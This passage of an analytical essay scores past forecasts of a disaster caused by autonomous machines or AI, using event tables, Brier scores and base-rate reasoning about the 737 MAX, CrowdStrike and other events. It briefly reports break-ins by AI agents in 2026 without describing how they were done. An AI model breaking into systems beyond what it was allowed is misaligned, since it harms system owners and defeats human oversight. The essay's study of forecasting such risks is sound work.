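| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | no | nearly, 189 and 157 | no | yes | partly |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | no | unconfirmed | no, harm intended | no, harm intended | no |
| Cruise, 2023 | no | no deaths | yes | yes | no |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | no | none confirmed | no | yes | no |
| School strike in Iran, 2026 | no | possibly | unclear | unclear | unclear |
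| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | no | no deaths | yes | yes | partly |

No event passes every test on either reading. Excluding the school strike, the events that pass or arguably pass the narrow test of cause killed one person in total, Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

The verdict on the 737 MAX may be the most debatable, because its MCAS software repeatedly overrode the pilots and so seems like an autonomous machine that caused a disaster. MCAS followed a fixed rule about one sensor, though, much as the Washington trains followed a fixed rule about the track ahead. Anyone who counts MCAS as making a decision should also count the trains.

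### What a broad reading changes

Reading "autonomous" broadly changes the verdict on cause from "no" to "yes" for Air France, the Washington Metro, the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital, the 737 MAX and CrowdStrike. Under that reading, only the Air France crash meets the criteria for date, size and cause. A determined defender of the 2007 prediction could argue that the disaster happened within two years and only the political response failed to follow. Airlines replaced sensors and retrained pilots, but governments created no new institutions.

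But by the same reading, the prediction had already come true before anyone made it. In 1994, a China Airlines pilot landing at Nagoya in Japan accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for climbing away. The crew tried to push the nose down while the autopilot pushed it up, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. This is a better example of a machine causing a disaster than the Air France crash, and it happened 13 years before CNET reported the prediction that such a disaster was a few years away.

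How broadly AI is defined also affects forecasts that are still open. If any automatic software counted as AI, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 would have settled the Metaculus question about a $1 billion malfunction. Metaculus was still collecting forecasts on that question in 2025, so the outage evidently did not qualify.

### How the forecasts scored

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

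The 2007 prediction failed, because no qualifying disaster had happened by 2012. The speaker gave no probability, but 80 per cent confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.8², or 0.64, where lower is better. Someone who assumed a 5 per cent yearly rate over three years would have predicted 14 per cent and scored 0.02. On the ordinary reading, the political half of the prediction remains untested.

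Pew's 2006 scenario for 2020 also seems to have failed. Automated agents had not pushed people out of surveillance and security by then, and nobody has identified an irreversible danger from them. The 54 per cent who disagreed were therefore right. Arent Greve, who gave the scenario about 30 per cent, scores 0.09. The verdict can't be quite final, because the scenario was about dangers that people would recognize only when it was too late. A supporter could argue that those dangers exist but have not yet been recognized.

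The anonymous Pew respondent who expected a banking collapse, an outcry and new laws came close to what happened. Large banks failed in 2008, the public was furious, and Congress passed a banking law in 2010, so the forecast would count as a success if judged only by its outcome. But the respondent was thinking of failures in data and security, while the main causes were bad loans and too much borrowing.

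The final forecasts on the two Metaculus questions about AI cyberattacks that closed with the answer "no" score almost perfectly, but the forecasts from the day each question opened would be a better test. Manifold's probabilities for a disaster in 2025, 15 per cent in July and 8 per cent in October, are slightly more informative. None of the candidates in the table dates from 2025, so if the market's creator agrees that nothing qualified, those forecasts score 0.02 and 0.01. A forecast of zero would have scored even better, so one year without a disaster is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

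| Forecast | Verdict | Does a broad reading of "autonomous" change it? |
|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2007: disaster and response | failed | no, the response is still missing |
| CNET, 2007: disaster alone | failed | yes, because of Air France |
| Wallach and Allen, 2008: disaster at some time | cannot fail | yes, it would already have come true |
| Pew, 2006: irreversible danger by 2020 | apparently failed | no |
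| Metaculus: two AI cyberattack questions | no disaster, as forecast | no |
| Metaculus: $1 billion malfunction before 2032 | open | yes, because of CrowdStrike |

Wallach and Allen made one forecast with a time frame. In the same Moral Machines post, they expected computer scientists to spend the next five to ten years on machines for fairly limited settings, such as finance, medicine and household service. That was broadly right up to 2018, when most working AI systems still did one kind of task.

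### What the years without a disaster prove

The Metaculus forecast of October 2025 implies a 23 per cent chance of a disaster each year. At that rate, the chance of three years passing without one is 0.77³, or 46 per cent, so three years without a disaster would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

Three years without such a disaster would still be some evidence against a yearly rate of 23 per cent. The LEAP experts' answers implied about 4 per cent a year, though for a disaster with a different threshold. Suppose someone thinks 23 per cent and 4 per cent are equally likely to be the true yearly rate for the same disaster. Three quiet years have a 46 per cent chance under the higher rate and an 88 per cent chance under the lower one, so after them that person should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to 0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.88), or about 34 per cent. Under the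 higher rate, the chance of an unbroken quiet run would take between 11 and 12 years to fall below 5 per cent.

By early December 2026, only about 14 months had passed since the October forecast. Even if the chance of a disaster were 23 per cent a year, there would be a 74 per cent chance of none in that time. So if the school strike turns out not to qualify, the lack of a qualifying disaster so far is very weak evidence about who is right.

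The annual rate also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean forecast. In January 2025, the median on Metaculus was 75 per cent, but the mean was 64 per cent because a minority of forecasters thought a disaster much less likely. The mean implies a chance of about 14 per cent a year, which raises the chance of three years without a disaster to 64 per cent.

The longer record since 2007 is stronger evidence, at least about the past. On the narrow reading, and again leaving aside the school strike, no accident of the size the CNET prediction implied has happened in 19 years. If the yearly rate had been 23 per cent throughout, the chance of that would have been less than 1 per cent. At any constant rate above about 15 per cent, it would have been less than 5 per cent. Someone who in 2007 expected a disaster "within a few years" therefore probably overestimated the rate and was not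 just unlucky.

This reasoning does not carry over to the next few years, because the rate may not stay constant. In 2007 hardly any machines that fit the narrow reading controlled anything dangerous, but by 2026 companies were running thousands of agents at once.

Near misses could help forecasters estimate the risk of a catastrophe, since they are more common than disasters. If one in 50 serious break-ins by AI agents led to a catastrophe, ten break-ins would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. But nobody knows whether the rate is one in 50 or one in 50,000. Forecasters can't work it out from the incident databases, because no break-in has yet led to a catastrophe and the number of unreported break-ins is unknown.

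### Forgotten warnings and vague ones

People mostly look up old predictions after something has happened, which makes forecasters look better than they were. Suppose twenty people with no special knowledge each predict a disaster in a different one of the next twenty years. If a disaster comes in the twelfth year, the person who picked that year will seem to have foreseen it, and journalists will ask them what happens next, while the other nineteen predictions will mostly be forgotten.

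Wallach and Allen (2012) quoted an interview with Urs Hölzle, then a vice president at Google, about the dangers of automating large computer systems: "You can shut down all machines automatically if you have a bug." Hölzle was describing a general problem in his own work, with no company or date in mind, but his remark now reads like a prediction of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Nobody would have picked it out as a forecast if the outage had not happened.

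The CNET prediction is itself a survivor of this kind. Interest in it has grown because AI agents now do alarming things, while other forecasts from 2007, about technologies that failed, get no attention. It is therefore a poor guide to what people expected at the time. The Pew survey is a better guide because its organizers recorded every participant's answer before anyone knew the outcome. Most participants did not expect the scenario to happen.

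Failed reassurances disappear in the same way, because people who wrongly call a system safe usually stop saying so. Those who are right get no credit. American regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, and people remember that decision because a second plane crashed within months. The files of regulators and companies may contain many similar judgements about machines that never failed.

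No event can contradict a vague forecast, such as "just a matter of time" or Amodei's warning of what agents "could be capable" of. In the article that Wallach and Allen announced on their blog in 2012, Wallach wrote that disasters and the reaction to them "can" hold back technology in irrational ways, and a single case in all of history would prove him right. Such statements may well be true and can be useful as advice, but they can't show that a forecaster is accurate.

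In August 2012, almost five years after the CNET article, Knight Capital's software flooded the stock market with orders. Wallach and Allen could have said that the disaster they predicted had begun. To their credit, they did not, and their blog only quoted a newspaper's description of the event and linked to the source.
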